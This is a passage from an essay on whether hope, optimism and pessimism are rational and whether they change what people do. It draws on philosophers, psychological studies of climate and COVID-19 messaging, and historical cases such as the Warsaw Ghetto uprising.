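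Hope can be rational when it gives someone the nerve to do what is already reasonable. Moellendorf imagines a bold course of action, with a 30% chance of a benefit worth 100 and a burden of 20, and a cautious one, with a 70% chance of a benefit worth 20 and a burden of 2. He values them at 0.3 × (100 − 20) = 24 and 0.7 × (20 − 2) = 12.6, so the bold course is better, and hope may help a nervous person choose it. But his calculation counts the burden only when people succeed. Campaigners bear it either way, and the values are then 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 and 0.7 × 20 − 2 = 12. On these figures the cautious course is better, and hope would push a person into the wrong choice. Moellendorf's point holds with different numbers, since the bold course would be worth 20 if its burden were only 10, but people should compare the values before using hope to strengthen their resolve.

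Rioux (2022) suggests in *Hope as a Source of Grit* that hope may do more than this. She links it to an inclination to take risks, and relies on a theory of rational choice that lets people give a possible gain more weight than its probability. Suppose the station campaign took 150 hours and had an expected benefit of 100. Under the ordinary rule, it would not be worth doing. A person who weights a 2% chance as though it were 4% would put the benefit at 200 and go ahead, and on this theory she need not be irrational. But over a hundred such campaigns, she would spend 15,000 hours and could expect to gain only 10,000. The argument is easier to accept for a project that somebody takes on once in her life than for a habit of taking on projects that are unlikely to succeed.

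Blöser and Stahl (2017), in *Fundamental Hope and Practical Identity*, think the practical test is too narrow. Some hopes are part of who a person is, such as a political activist's hope for the end of world hunger. She would have a reason to keep that hope even if it brought her no benefit, because losing it would mean losing an important part of herself. Equally, a patient might refuse a comforting hope because it does not fit his idea of himself as a rational person. This matches how people talk about causes they have given their lives to. But a woman known throughout her village for campaigning for a station will also find it harder to notice when the station has become impossible.

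### James and the leap

So far, Nora and Tom have responded differently to the same fixed chance of success. The American philosopher William James thought that people's confidence could sometimes change that chance.

In *Pragmatism* (1907), James used "optimism" and "pessimism" much as Solnit does. His optimist thinks the world's salvation is inevitable, and his pessimist thinks it is impossible. He called the position in between meliorism, the view that salvation is possible and becomes more probable as more of its conditions are met. This is close to Solnit's view, but it explains more clearly how a person might influence the outcome, which is by supplying one of the conditions.

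The mathematician W. K. Clifford had argued that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. In his 1896 lecture "The Will to Believe", William James replied that in some cases "faith in a fact can help create the fact". A few robbers can loot a whole train of brave passengers, he wrote, because each passenger fears that nobody will back him up if he resists. If they all believed that the others would rise with them, they would all rise. In another essay, James describes a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a dangerous leap. The climber will probably make it if he trusts himself and probably fall if he hesitates.

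Everything depends on whether confidence itself raises the chance of success. The figures here are invented.

| | Chance if doubtful | Chance if confident | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climber making the leap | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Station campaign | 0.01 | 0.02 | +0.01 |
| Lottery ticket | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 | 0 |
| Student who is too sure of herself to revise | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

James's argument works for the climber because confidence helps him, and once he has it, his belief that he will succeed is probably true. Confidence does nothing for the lottery player and harms the student.

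Suppose the campaign has a 2% chance of success only if both campaigners commit fully, and 1% if either is half-hearted. If Tom goes on despairing, the campaign is worth 0.01 × 5,000 − 60 = −10 hours to him, and he would do better to stay at home. If he regains hope, it is worth 0.02 × 5,000 − 60 = +40 hours. Pessimism about the campaign can therefore be self-fulfilling. Pettit similarly argues that people who find a 10% chance of success depressing may reduce it further. Whether hope makes people work harder is an empirical question, but if it does, Tom has a reason to regain it.

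But he has no reason to believe that the campaign will win, because it will fail 98 times in 100 even with both of them in high spirits. A false belief could also do him more harm than good. If Tom talked himself into a 50% chance, he would value the station at 2,500 hours and turn down the county's bus, giving up 400 certain hours for 40 expected ones. James allowed such belief only on questions that evidence cannot settle, and there is a good deal of evidence about how often old stations reopen.

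Rioux (2024), in *Hope: A Solution to the Puzzle of Difficult Action*, argues that hope can give people the benefits of confidence without the belief that they will succeed. She is answering Berislav Marušić, who holds that if success depends only on your own efforts, you have not seriously decided to do something unless you believe that you will do it. Rioux's example is Betsy, who has a poor record with exercise and decides to run a marathon. Betsy believes neither that she will manage it nor that she won't. She hopes to, and because she keeps the possibility in mind, she looks for ways to make it happen, such as running with a partner and paying for a coach. Someone who already believed she would succeed might think the coach a waste of money.

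Rioux applies the same reasoning to promises. A smoker who has nearly set fire to his house wants to promise his family that he will quit. She thinks he should not, because a promise would invite them to rely on his quitting, and he has failed too often to have good grounds to believe he will. He can tell them that he has decided to quit and hopes to succeed. Campaigners could follow the same rule when they ask people for money.

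James's example of a train robbery is harder to deal with this way. Whether the passengers all expect one another to rise against the robbers or to stay seated, their expectation will prove correct. But one confident passenger in a frightened carriage will probably get shot, so the confidence has to be shared, and each passenger has to know that it is. Pettit suggests that groups solve this problem by ceremonially agreeing to act as if everyone will do their part, and that they fall apart when members drift back to their private doubts. This argument supports public commitment more strongly than private optimism.

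### Spinoza, Schopenhauer and Nietzsche

Wishful thinking is letting one's desire for an outcome raise one's estimate of how likely it is. Milona considers this the real danger of hope. Martin worries more that hopeful people will get lost in their fantasies and neglect the means of achieving them.

The nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer called hope a "folly of the heart" because it presents what we wish for as probable. He thought it often stops people from seeing facts that matter, though he allowed that it can also motivate the intellect. If he was right, it will be difficult to hope wholeheartedly while keeping an honest estimate of the odds, as Martin and Chignell recommend. After a year of dwelling on the possibility, Nora may find that her estimate has risen from 2% to 10% without any new evidence, and that she is no longer willing to take the bus. She could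 protect herself by writing down her estimate before she starts and checking it against what happened to other villages that campaigned for a station.

In the seventeenth century, Baruch Spinoza objected that people hope only because they fail to see that everything happens by necessity. Nora could accept this necessity and still hope, because she doesn't know which outcome is necessary and, as Chrysippus saw, her own efforts may help to bring it about. Spinoza's other objection, that hope always comes with fear and so makes people superstitious, is stronger. Nora has more bad nights over the station than if she had never hoped for it. But Spinoza also thought that hope plays a larger part than fear in the life of a free people.

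Friedrich Nietzsche's criticism is the hardest to answer. In the Greek myth, Pandora opens a jar and all the evils escape into the world, leaving only hope inside. Nietzsche called hope "the worst of all evils" because it prolongs people's torments. Pettit counts it as an advantage that hope holds steady when the evidence turns bad, but that steadiness is what Nietzsche objects to. Suppose that in the campaign's third year a developer builds houses on the old track, and the chance of a station falls to one in a thousand. Going on is now worth 5 hours, and Nora still has 20 hours of work to do. She should stop, but her hope will make that hard. She needs a hope that lasts through small setbacks, such as rude letters, but ends when something like the new houses makes success very unlikely. She and Tom could agree at the start, while they are calm, on the events that would end the campaign.

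In *Human, All Too Human* (1878), Nietzsche wrote that people may reasonably hope to change society only when they believe that they and their equals have more strength "in heart and head" than those who represent the existing order. He added that this belief is usually presumption. This is a fair warning to anyone who expects to win, but it is too strict as a condition on hoping. It would rule out every campaign whose members think they are the weaker side, including some, like Nora's, that are worth undertaking.

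## Do hope, optimism and pessimism change how much people do?

Tom has a reason to regain his hope only if hoping would make him work harder on the station campaign. Solnit relies on a similar assumption when she says that certainty excuses inaction. Whether feeling certain of the outcome makes people do less is a question for psychologists.

Psychologists have rarely studied exactly the people Solnit describes. They usually measure optimism with the Life Orientation Test, which asks people how far they agree with statements such as "I'm always optimistic about my future". The John Templeton Foundation (2020) points out that the answers lie along a spectrum, so sorting people into optimists and pessimists is a mistake. Someone with a high score expects things to go well, but she may think they will only if she makes an effort.

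Hope and optimism respond differently to the odds. *Giving hope a sporting chance* (2016) surveyed committed supporters of football teams at the bottom of the table. Their optimism rose steadily with their team's chances, but their hope rose sharply as soon as a win was possible at all. Voters showed the same pattern before state elections. This fits the standard philosophical account, in which a person can hope despite poor odds.

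### Does fatalism make people lazy?

Alexander of Aphrodisias thought it safer not to believe in fate, in case the belief made people lazy. Psychologists have tested something close to this by giving people texts arguing that free will is an illusion. Oliver Genschow and colleagues (2023) pooled 145 such experiments in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*. The texts weakened belief in free will, but the researchers found no good evidence that this changed how people behaved. That result fits Chrysippus's view that a determinist need not accept the Lazy Argument.

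Researchers used the COVID-19 pandemic to study fatalism. Akesson (2020), in *Beliefs and behaviors about COVID-19*, registered an experiment that ran online from 26 to 29 March 2020. The researchers randomly showed participants either a high or a low expert estimate of how many people each infected person infects, which let them estimate how beliefs about infectiousness affect willingness to keep away from other people. In the full paper, *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Akesson and colleagues report on 3,610 people in the United States and Britain. The more infectious people thought the virus was, the less willing they were to take precautions, which the researchers called the fatalism effect.

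A simple calculation shows why someone might reason this way. Suppose a man has 10 risky contacts a month and could cut them to 5.

| Chance of infection per contact | With 10 contacts | With 5 contacts | Reduction from being careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| 10% | 65% | 41% | 24 points |
| 50% | 99.9% | 97% | 3 points |

Someone who thinks the virus spreads very easily expects to catch it anyway, so he has even less to gain from being careful than if he thought it hardly spread at all. Like Solnit's pessimist, he reasons correctly from a belief that is probably wrong, because Akesson's participants greatly overestimated how infectious the virus was. He also leaves out the people he might infect. The experiment measured willingness, not behaviour, and the researchers registered it a month after collecting the data, so the registration does not show that they planned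 the analysis in advance.

Hayes and Clerk (2021), in *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, tried to change people's fatalism. They surveyed 1,025 Americans online on 27 March 2020 and kept the 851 who passed their checks. Some participants first read an article arguing that the virus was unstoppable and should run its course. Others read one arguing that social distancing worked and would buy time for a vaccine, and the rest read nothing. Everyone then rated statements about whether their own actions could slow the virus and whether they planned to keep their distance and stay isolated.

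Psychologists often report the gap between two groups as *d*, the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. A *d* of 0.2 is usually called small. The gloomy article raised fatalism by 0.17 standard deviations but did not change support for precautions (*d* = 0.00). The optimistic article lowered fatalism by 0.22 standard deviations and raised support for precautions by 0.21.

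Yet in the same sample fatalism and support for precautions had a correlation of −0.78, which is very strong on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. If fatalism caused all of this relationship, the gloomy article should have reduced support by about 0.17 × 0.78 = 0.13. With around 280 people in each group, the margin of error was about 0.17 either way, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. The correlation is also probably inflated, because someone who agrees that social distancing is a bad way to fight the virus is unlikely to say a minute later that she supports it.

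Jankowski, Sik and Job (2025), in *The relationship between lay beliefs about the world and pandemic-related beliefs*, studied the belief that the world has a fixed nature which people cannot do much to change. In their first study, of 181 Americans, those who held this belief more strongly had changed their behaviour less during the pandemic (a correlation of −0.20) and were less willing to get vaccinated (−0.28). Participants could also do a dull memory task for as long as they liked, with each correct answer adding to a donation to a COVID-19 relief fund. A one standard deviation stronger belief in a fixed world was associated with 22% fewer correct answers.

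The researchers then tried to change the belief in four experiments, one with questions about COVID-19 and three with an imaginary pandemic. They found no effect on people's attitudes or on what people were inclined to do.

Solnit's word "excuses" suggests that people adopt gloomy beliefs to justify doing nothing. In their last study, Jankowski and colleagues asked 410 people to imagine either following the rules in a pandemic or failing to. If fatalism is an excuse, those who imagined failing should have come to see the world as harder to change, but they did not. This is a weak test, because people don't need an excuse for a lapse they only imagined. Hayes and Clerk offer Solnit slightly more support. More fatalistic people in their sample were more depressed but less afraid and less insecure, so fatalism may bring some comfort.

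### Good news and daydreams

In 2014 the world's carbon emissions did not grow, for the first time in 40 years. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, asked whether this news would encourage people. They gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. Those who read the optimistic message felt less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to help cut emissions than those who read the pessimistic one. The optimistic message also did not make people feel more able to help. In a separate survey of 574 people, motivation was strongly related to negative emotions and much more weakly related to hopeful ones.

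This is the best experimental support for Solnit's criticism of optimists. The optimistic message reported progress but did not promise success, and readers seem to have concluded that the problem was less urgent. They may have thought they had less influence because they raised their estimate of what would happen without their help, but not of what would happen with it. However, the experiment compared the optimistic message with a pessimistic one, so part of the gap may come from the pessimistic message motivating people. The British Psychological Society describes later research in which pessimistic endings to climate appeals worked better than optimistic ones, though not equally well with every group.

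Optimism in interpreting evidence may matter as well as optimism about the outcome. In *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* (2025), researchers had participants make estimates about climate change and revise them after seeing new information. People who took in good news more readily than bad reported doing less to help the environment. One of the studies followed up four weeks later, which makes it more informative than most surveys, but the bias was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the difference in behaviour.

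The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has long distinguished two kinds of positive thinking: expectations, which are judgements about how likely success is, and positive fantasies, which are pleasant daydreams about already having succeeded. In 1991, Oettingen and Thomas Wadden reported on 25 obese women who had joined a weight-loss programme. After a year, the women who had expected to succeed had lost about 12 kilograms more than those who had doubted it. But those with the most positive daydreams had lost about 11 kilograms less than those who had pictured the process more negatively. In later experiments, Oettingen and Heather Kappes found that daydreaming about an ideal future lowered people's energy, measured partly by blood pressure. Enjoying success in imagination seems to make people relax.

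These findings are awkward for Bovens, who thinks that hope consists partly in such imagining. Oettingen's remedy is mental contrasting, in which people picture the goal and then the main obstacle to it. Nora would picture the 7:52 pulling in and then the county's transport budget. Cross and Sheffield (2019) pooled trials on health habits and estimated an effect of about 0.28 after up to four weeks. But in Oettingen's experiments, mental contrasting made people more committed when they thought success likely and *less* committed when they thought it unlikely. It might well lead Nora to drop a campaign that has a 2% chance but is worth her time. The method suits goals that people can probably reach, such as exercising more, better than long shots with a large prize.

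### What people are hopeful about

One person can be hopeful about the climate because they trust voters to demand change, and another because they trust nature to correct the problem. In April 2013, researchers asked 674 Americans who accepted that global warming was happening an open-ended question about what, if anything, made them hopeful that it could be reduced. Of those who replied, 17% wrote that nothing did, which was the most common answer, and 16% mentioned people making an effort. Others mentioned God or the planet's natural cycles.

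That December the researchers turned the answers into statements and had 1,310 Americans rate them. They also measured participants' support for climate policies and their willingness to take political action, such as signing a petition, if someone they liked and respected asked them to.

| Attitude | What people with this attitude think | Correlation with support for policies | Correlation with willingness to act |
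|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | People will reduce global warming | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| False hope | Nature, God or technology will deal with it | −0.44 | −0.43 |
| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to do enough | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Fatalistic doubt | Humans cannot affect it, or it is too late | −0.40 | −0.43 |

Doubt about whether people would do enough was associated with slightly more willingness to act, which fits Solnit's view that uncertainty leaves room for action. Willingness was greatest among people who had both this doubt and constructive hope.

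False hope and fatalistic doubt are close to the beliefs of Solnit's optimist and pessimist, and they had a correlation of 0.64, so to a large extent the same people held both. One person can hold both because someone who thinks that nature controls the climate can agree both that nature will take care of the problem and that you can't fight Mother Nature. But such a person may doubt that humans are causing the warming, and that doubt, rather than certainty about the future, would then explain why she does not support climate policies.

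*Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) pooled 46 studies, from 38 papers, on the link between hope and action on the climate. "Hopium", a blend of hope and opium, is a mocking word for hope that soothes people into doing nothing. On average, more hopeful people were a little more engaged (a correlation of 0.18). The correlation with engagement was 0.40 for hope about actions that people could take themselves, 0.13 for general hope about the climate, and −0.40 for hope based on thinking that the problem was not serious.

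Hope for the wrong thing may also hold people back in political struggles. In the four studies of *A Darker Side of Hope*, members of disadvantaged groups who hoped for harmony with the dominant group were less motivated to take collective action. The researchers contrast this with hope for equality, which groups can lack even when they live in harmony.

### Which comes first, hope or action?

All these correlations could arise even if hope never led anyone to act. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 1,000 are campaigners, that campaigning raises a person's chance of feeling hopeful from 30% to 60%, and that hope has no effect on campaigning. The town would then have 60 hopeful campaigners and 270 hopeful people who do not campaign. In a survey, 18% of the hopeful people (60 of 330) would be campaigners, compared with 6% of the others (40 of 670), so hope would appear to triple a person's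 chance of campaigning.

Campaigning seems to make some people hopeful. Interviewers at a climate march met people who said they had felt no hope until they arrived and saw how many others had come. Other marchers had no hope at all and came out of duty. In a two-wave survey of 429 Palestinians in the West Bank, people who faced setbacks wanted to feel hope, but only those who believed that Palestinians could achieve something together managed to feel it. A third factor, such as good health, a secure income or a lively circle of friends, could also make people both hopeful and active.

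Measuring hope before action helps rule out that the action caused the hope, but Geiger and colleagues found that none of the 22 purely correlational studies they reviewed had done this. Graham and Mujcic (2025) did so in the largest recent study, *Hope and the Life Course*, but for outcomes other than action. They followed 25,000 Australian adults from 2007 to 2021 and found that the more hopeful ones later had better health, jobs and education and were less lonely. These later outcomes cannot have caused the earlier hope, but something earlier in people's lives could have caused both.

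### Raising hope by experiment

Experiments can test whether hope changes engagement by randomly assigning who gets a hopeful message. Geiger and colleagues found that such messages had an average effect on engagement of *d* = 0.08. This means that a randomly chosen person who had received a hopeful message would be more engaged than one who had not about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the messages did nothing. The most common approach, telling people that society could solve the problem, had an effect of 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Longer exercises, such as training programmes or computer simulations, had a much larger effect of 0.49, but that estimate is less reliable because it comes from only two exercises.

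Part of the reason is that the messages did not make people much more hopeful. They raised hope by 0.31 on average, and multiplying that by the correlation of 0.18 gives an expected effect on engagement of about 0.06, close to the observed effect. The small effect is therefore compatible with hope increasing engagement. But if it did, messages that raised hope more should also have raised engagement more, and once Geiger and colleagues excluded one unusual study, they did not.

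Van Zomeren, Pauls and Cohen-Chen (2019), in *Is hope good for motivating collective action*, tried to distinguish hope that helps people tackle a problem from hope that only helps them feel better about it. In three experiments with 1,020 Americans, they told some people that the world could still meet its target of limiting warming to 2°C, and others that this was nearly impossible. The first group was more hopeful each time but no more willing to join a protest. The researchers concluded that in this context hope mainly helps people manage their feelings.

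The first experiment, which had 288 participants, calls for some caution. On a scale from 1 to 6, the people who had read that success was nearly impossible still rated the possibility of solving the problem at 4.0, against 4.6 for the others. Their hope was 4.2, against 4.4 for the others. Few of them can have been close to despair. The experiment compared fairly hopeful people with slightly more hopeful ones, so it gives little evidence about what would happen if someone like Solnit's pessimist stopped being certain.

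*The Role Of Hope In Promoting Participation In Collective Action*, in Science Trends, describes earlier experiments by Cohen-Chen and van Zomeren on hope and "group efficacy", the belief that one's group can achieve its aims by acting together. In the conflict between Israelis and Palestinians, where hope was low, raising this belief did not make people more willing to act. In two further experiments, on the privatisation of Britain's health service and on American gun control, the researchers varied both hope and group efficacy. Believing in their group's power made people more willing to act only if they also thought change was possible.

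The two sets of results are consistent if hope, like uncertainty, is necessary but not sufficient for action. People who think change is possible still need to think their own group can bring it about. It may also help if they think their opponents can change. In *Beliefs About the Malleability of Immoral Groups Facilitate Collective Action*, Cohen-Chen, Halperin and colleagues proposed that people who believe a hostile group can change will be more willing to act against it, because they will have more faith in their own group's efforts. Their evidence supported this.

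Studies of imagined futures have found something similar. In two experiments with a total of 853 people, imagining a society that had adapted well to climate change raised hope, which was associated with more collective action. *From imagination to activism* (2024) found that a vision of a different society motivates people mainly by showing them what they could do together, and less by persuading them that their own contribution counts. Both findings rely partly on correlation, because people were randomly assigned what to imagine but not how hopeful to become.

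In a randomised trial reported in *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* (2025), a single positive "selfie" video did not make teenagers more inclined to act. The researchers were not very surprised and suggest showing a series of videos instead.

### Gloom, and the gap between saying and doing

Most of these researchers measured what people said they would do. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions and checked whether their behaviour changed too. A change in intention of 0.66 led to a change in behaviour of only 0.36. At that rate, we should expect a hopeful message that raises intentions by 0.08 to change behaviour by about 0.04.

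Anspach and Draguljic (2025) compared intentions with behaviour directly. They wrote appeals for invented advocacy organisations. Some appeals stressed what one person could achieve, and others stressed what a particular social group or the organisation could achieve. The appeals often made people more likely to say they would support the campaign, but changed what they did only in limited circumstances.

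The largest test of this kind covered 63 countries. According to *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, 258 researchers collected data from 59,508 eligible participants between July 2022 and July 2023. The researchers tried 11 ways of motivating people. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, measured belief in climate change, support for policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious number-spotting task that earned real trees for planting.

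One of the 11 methods was a gloomy text about the frightening consequences of climate change. It was the most effective at getting people to share information, raising the proportion who did so by 12 percentage points. Other methods worked best for belief and policy support, with gains of 2 to 3%. But none of the 11 got people to earn more trees, and several, including the gloomy text, led them to earn fewer. Sharing a post takes a second, while the tree task took sustained effort, so bad news may lead people to share it but not to put in more effort. The effects were mostly limited to people who already accepted climate change.

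In a large comparison of climate messages, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair and colleagues, 2025) found that stressing the impact of actions such as donating and volunteering reliably raised people's estimates of that impact but did not consistently get them to act. Information about their carbon footprint also failed. The best methods combined two or more approaches, for example by having people imagine a future scene that involved themselves or someone close to them. Solnit's essays try to persuade readers that what they do matters, but people can apparently accept that without doing more.

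In a large online experiment reported in *Chilling results*, Lohmann, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2024) found that simply asking people to help with climate change worked at least as well as appealing to good feelings, bad feelings or what other people do.

### Solnit's pessimists and optimists

Solnit is right that pessimists act less, if pessimists are people who think nothing they do will matter. It is less clear that the belief is the cause. Akesson's experiment suggests that it sometimes is. Experiments that tried to make people more fatalistic have found little effect, but they were too short to do more than nudge opinions people had held for years. The claim also fits fatalists much better than people who are merely gloomy. Worried and distressed people are often more motivated, and Solnit would agree that feeling bad doesn't stop people from acting.

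There is slightly better evidence that optimism makes people do less. In Hornsey and Fielding's experiment, people randomly assigned to read the good news became less concerned. In the surveys, people who expect the problem to solve itself also do less about it. Still, the experiment is a single study of one subject, and it measured motivation rather than action.

The evidence is weakest for the encouraging side of Solnit's argument, that people who give up their certainty will start to act. William James's climber needed only confidence to make his leap, but most people who become a little more hopeful about the climate do not behave very differently, at least in the few minutes researchers usually watch them. Solnit's hope is a habit that people keep up for years, often alongside other campaigners, and only 3 of the 24 experiments that Geiger and colleagues collected looked for later effects.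 These experiments cannot show whether hope keeps activists going through a decade of setbacks or, as the philosopher Mara van der Lugt fears, burns them out when it is disappointed. Researchers would have to follow campaigners to find out, but they have mostly studied people who had never joined a campaign.

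## Is there reason to act without any hope of success?

Campaigners may be able to get through a decade of setbacks without expecting to win. In *Hopeful Pessimism*, the philosopher Mara van der Lugt (2025) asks people, chiefly climate activists, to work for change while expecting nothing from it except the knowledge that they have done what morality requires. Solnit argues that people should act because they do not know what will happen. Van der Lugt goes further and holds that people could have good reason to act even if they knew they would lose.

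### What pessimists believe

In her essay *Pessimism*, van der Lugt traces the words "optimism" and "pessimism" to an eighteenth-century argument about why a good God would permit suffering. Jesuit writers coined "optimism" to mock the philosopher Leibniz, who held that this is the best of all possible worlds, and "pessimism" for the opposing view. Pessimists such as Voltaire objected that the optimists were explaining suffering away. Van der Lugt thinks that most philosophical pessimists refuse to assume that things will get better, but don't predict that they will get worse.

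These people differ from Solnit's pessimists, who feel sure the worst will happen and use that as an excuse not to act. Van der Lugt calls that attitude fatalism, condemns it as firmly as Solnit does, and agrees with her that optimists can fall into it too. So far the two writers differ only in vocabulary. Van der Lugt treats Solnit as a model of hopeful pessimism, as Geoff Mann notes in the London Review of Books, though Solnit probably wouldn't accept the label.

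Jem Bendell, a British writer on social collapse, is a harder case for Solnit because he does claim to know something terrible. In *Let's tell the moodsplainers they're wrong and then get back to work*, Bendell (2023) says that modern societies cannot go on consuming as they do, and he names Solnit as a leading "moodsplainer". But he also says it is not too late to save as much of nature and humanity as possible. Like Solnit's boat owners in New Orleans, he is certain about one outcome and uncertain about many others, which is a consistent basis for action.

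Van der Lugt also claims that optimists give up sooner. New Humanist's *Why pessimists are best at finding hope in the darkness* quotes her description of optimistic campaigning as "quick to burn up, quick to burn out". This is plausible because someone who expects to win within two years will see a third year as a failure, while a pessimist will see it as normal. But hardly any studies of long-serving campaigners exist to test the claim, and exhaustion could also be what makes people gloomy.

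Duty may also attract fewer people than hope does. Mann asks who would join a movement that told them it was a moral failing not to have joined already. He points out that van der Lugt's models, such as Greta Thunberg, are not typical even of climate activists. But in Resilience's *Where do you find hope?*, a writer who has worked on social and ecological crises for more than three decades says that hope has never been a large part of his motivation, though he grants that it matters to most people.

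The French reviewer Rochelle, in *Espérer à l'ère de la crise climatique*, doubts that pessimism can be a virtue. If it is based on evidence, it is only a forecast, and if it is a habit of expecting the worst regardless of the evidence, it is a bias. He suggests that the real virtues in van der Lugt's account are ones such as courage and honesty. Someone who expects things to go well could have those too, so her case for acting has to rest on what she says about hope.

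She explains this with two versions of George Frederic Watts's painting *Hope*, one greenish and one blue. "Green hope" is the expectation of success. People with "blue hope" draw strength from what they do not know, and they also find value in commitment whatever its effect. Solnit's reason to act is the uncertainty, which disappears if people learn that they will lose. Only the value of commitment could justify a fight that is certain to fail.

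### The Warsaw Ghetto

Van der Lugt's main example of such a fight is the Warsaw Ghetto uprising. In the summer of 1942 the Germans deported about 265,000 Jews from the ghetto, nearly all to the killing centre at Treblinka. When the SS returned for the rest on 19 April 1943, some 750 poorly armed fighters resisted for 28 days, as Hyperallergic recounts in *On the Anniversary of the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising*. The Germans burned the ghetto down and killed or deported almost everyone in it. Van der Lugt thinks the revolt was right "for reasons of justice, dignity, and solidarity, if not victory".

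The fighters in the Warsaw Ghetto uprising did not expect to win. *The Forgotten Resistance* (Lehnstaedt, 2025) opens its chapter on the uprising with a poem in which people pray for a bloody battle so that they will not have to see the railway tracks. Four days into the fighting, the commander, Mordechai Anielewicz, wrote that his life's dream had come true because Jews in the ghetto were defending themselves.

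His letter helps explain how the fight could be worthwhile. The fighters had almost no influence over whether the SS would win, but whether Warsaw's Jews would meet the last deportation with weapons depended entirely on whether they fought. When the good that people want is part of the act itself, a bad forecast about its consequences gives them no reason to doubt that they will achieve that good.

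The case for resistance still depended heavily on what people expected to happen. The European remembrance network ENRS, in *Jewish Resistance in the Ghettos*, says that many Jews at first expected nothing worse than confinement, and that resistance became a fight for dignity once they understood that the Germans meant to kill them all. By then, fighting put little at risk that they were not about to lose anyway. In the Vilna ghetto in July 1943, the Gestapo demanded the commander of the Jewish underground, Yitzhak Wittenberg. Many residents still hoped to survive by working, and he surrendered at their insistence. The Germans emptied the ghetto two months later. The residents' forecast was wrong, but it was reasonable for them to ask whether a revolt would lead to the deaths of people who might otherwise survive, because dignity is a weaker reason to fight when fighting endangers others.

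The uprising also encouraged prisoners who revolted at Treblinka that August, which Solnit would probably emphasise. But few people would stop admiring the uprising if historians found that nobody at Treblinka had heard of it, so van der Lugt is right that its value does not depend on such effects. Defiance may be enough reason to fight even if, as Solnit writes in her foreword, it is not enough reason to hope.

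### Havel, Camus and the Crow

The Czech playwright Václav Havel described a hope of this kind in interviews from 1985 and 1986, a few years after the communist government released him from prison. In the extract on the Havel Center's *Disturbing the Peace* page, he defines hope as "the certainty that something makes sense, regardless of how it turns out". He calls it an ability to work for something because it is good, "not just" because it might succeed, so the chance of success can still count as a reason.

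Elsewhere in the book, Havel gives the example of a petition he signed in the early 1970s, which asked for an amnesty for political prisoners. The president ignored it. The novelist Milan Kundera thought that such petitioners mainly wanted to show off. Havel replied that when the prisoners came home, they said the petition had meant a great deal to them. He was right to reject Kundera's charge, but his defence still relies on a result, though a smaller one than the amnesty. If the prisoners had never heard of the petition, he would have needed a different defence. Many acts of solidarity similarly fail at their stated aim but let somebody know that they are not alone.

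Albert Camus gave a well-known picture of effort without success in *The Myth of Sisyphus* (1942). The gods have condemned Sisyphus to push a boulder up a hill forever, and it rolls back down each time. Camus thinks that Sisyphus rises above his punishment by fully understanding it and refusing to pretend otherwise, and that we must imagine him happy. Camus distrusted hope placed in "some great idea", religious or secular, according to The Irish Times' *Forget hope. Be a hopeful pessimist instead* (2025).

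Dr Rieux, in Camus's novel *The Plague* (1947), is a better model for an activist than Sisyphus, because nobody would be better off if Sisyphus's boulder stayed at the top. Rieux goes on treating patients although he thinks his victories never last. His reason is close to the one van der Lugt finds in Camus, that we owe it to other people to prevent their suffering as best we can. But doing this as best we can requires judging which actions are likely to succeed, so Rieux still has to care which serum works.

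Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) raises a different difficulty, that people may lose their understanding of what acting well would be. Lear discusses the Crow, a Native American people whom the United States moved onto a reservation in the 1880s. A Crow warrior had shown courage by planting a stick in the ground during battle and refusing to retreat past it. Once the battles ended, nothing could count as planting the stick, so the Crow could no longer succeed or fail at being brave in the old sense. Their chief, Plenty Coups, later said that "nothing happened" after the buffalo went away.

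As a boy, Plenty Coups had dreamed of a storm that flattened a forest and left a single tree, the home of the chickadee, a bird that learns by listening to others. The elders took the dream to mean that the Crow should learn from the white settlers and ally with them. Plenty Coups trusted that the Crow would find some worthwhile way to live, though he did not yet have the concepts to describe it. Lear calls this kind of hope for a good future radical hope.

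This is a problem for van der Lugt because a person whose values have lost their application cannot simply act on them. She answers that people facing climate change are not in that position, because "we know what we have to do". That is true of the goal, which is to cut emissions and protect people from the damage, but much less true of the means. People who agree on the goal still argue about nuclear power, carbon taxes and blocking roads, and they cannot settle those arguments by consulting their consciences.

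### Writers who reject hope

Some activists think that hope does harm. In his essay "Beyond Hope", reproduced on the blog How to Save the World, the American environmental writer Derrick Jensen defines hope as a longing for a future condition "over which you have no agency". He hopes that his plane will not crash, but he does not hope to eat tomorrow, because he will just do it. So instead of hoping that salmon survive, he does what he can to save them, as anyone would for something they love. In *Endgame*, Jensen compares people who give up hope to the Warsaw fighters, because those in power can no longer control them with promises or threats.

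Solnit shares Jensen's targets, such as trust that technology or a new president will fix things, and she would reply that hope in her sense demands action. His definition of hope is also too narrow, since the novice runner Betsy hopes to finish a marathon and is far from powerless over whether she does.

Jensen says that results matter to him but do not decide whether he makes the effort. Yet in *To Live or Not to Live*, a later essay in Orion, he writes that if our actions create even a one-thousandth of 1% chance of a better outcome, we have a duty to act. That argument depends on results, and it works because the stakes are so large. A 0.00001 chance of saving eight billion people saves 80,000 lives on average, while the same chance of getting Nora's railway station, which would save her 5,000 hours, is worth three minutes of her time. Even for the planet, the argument shows only that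 acting is better than doing nothing. A plan with a 1% chance of the same outcome would be a thousand times better.

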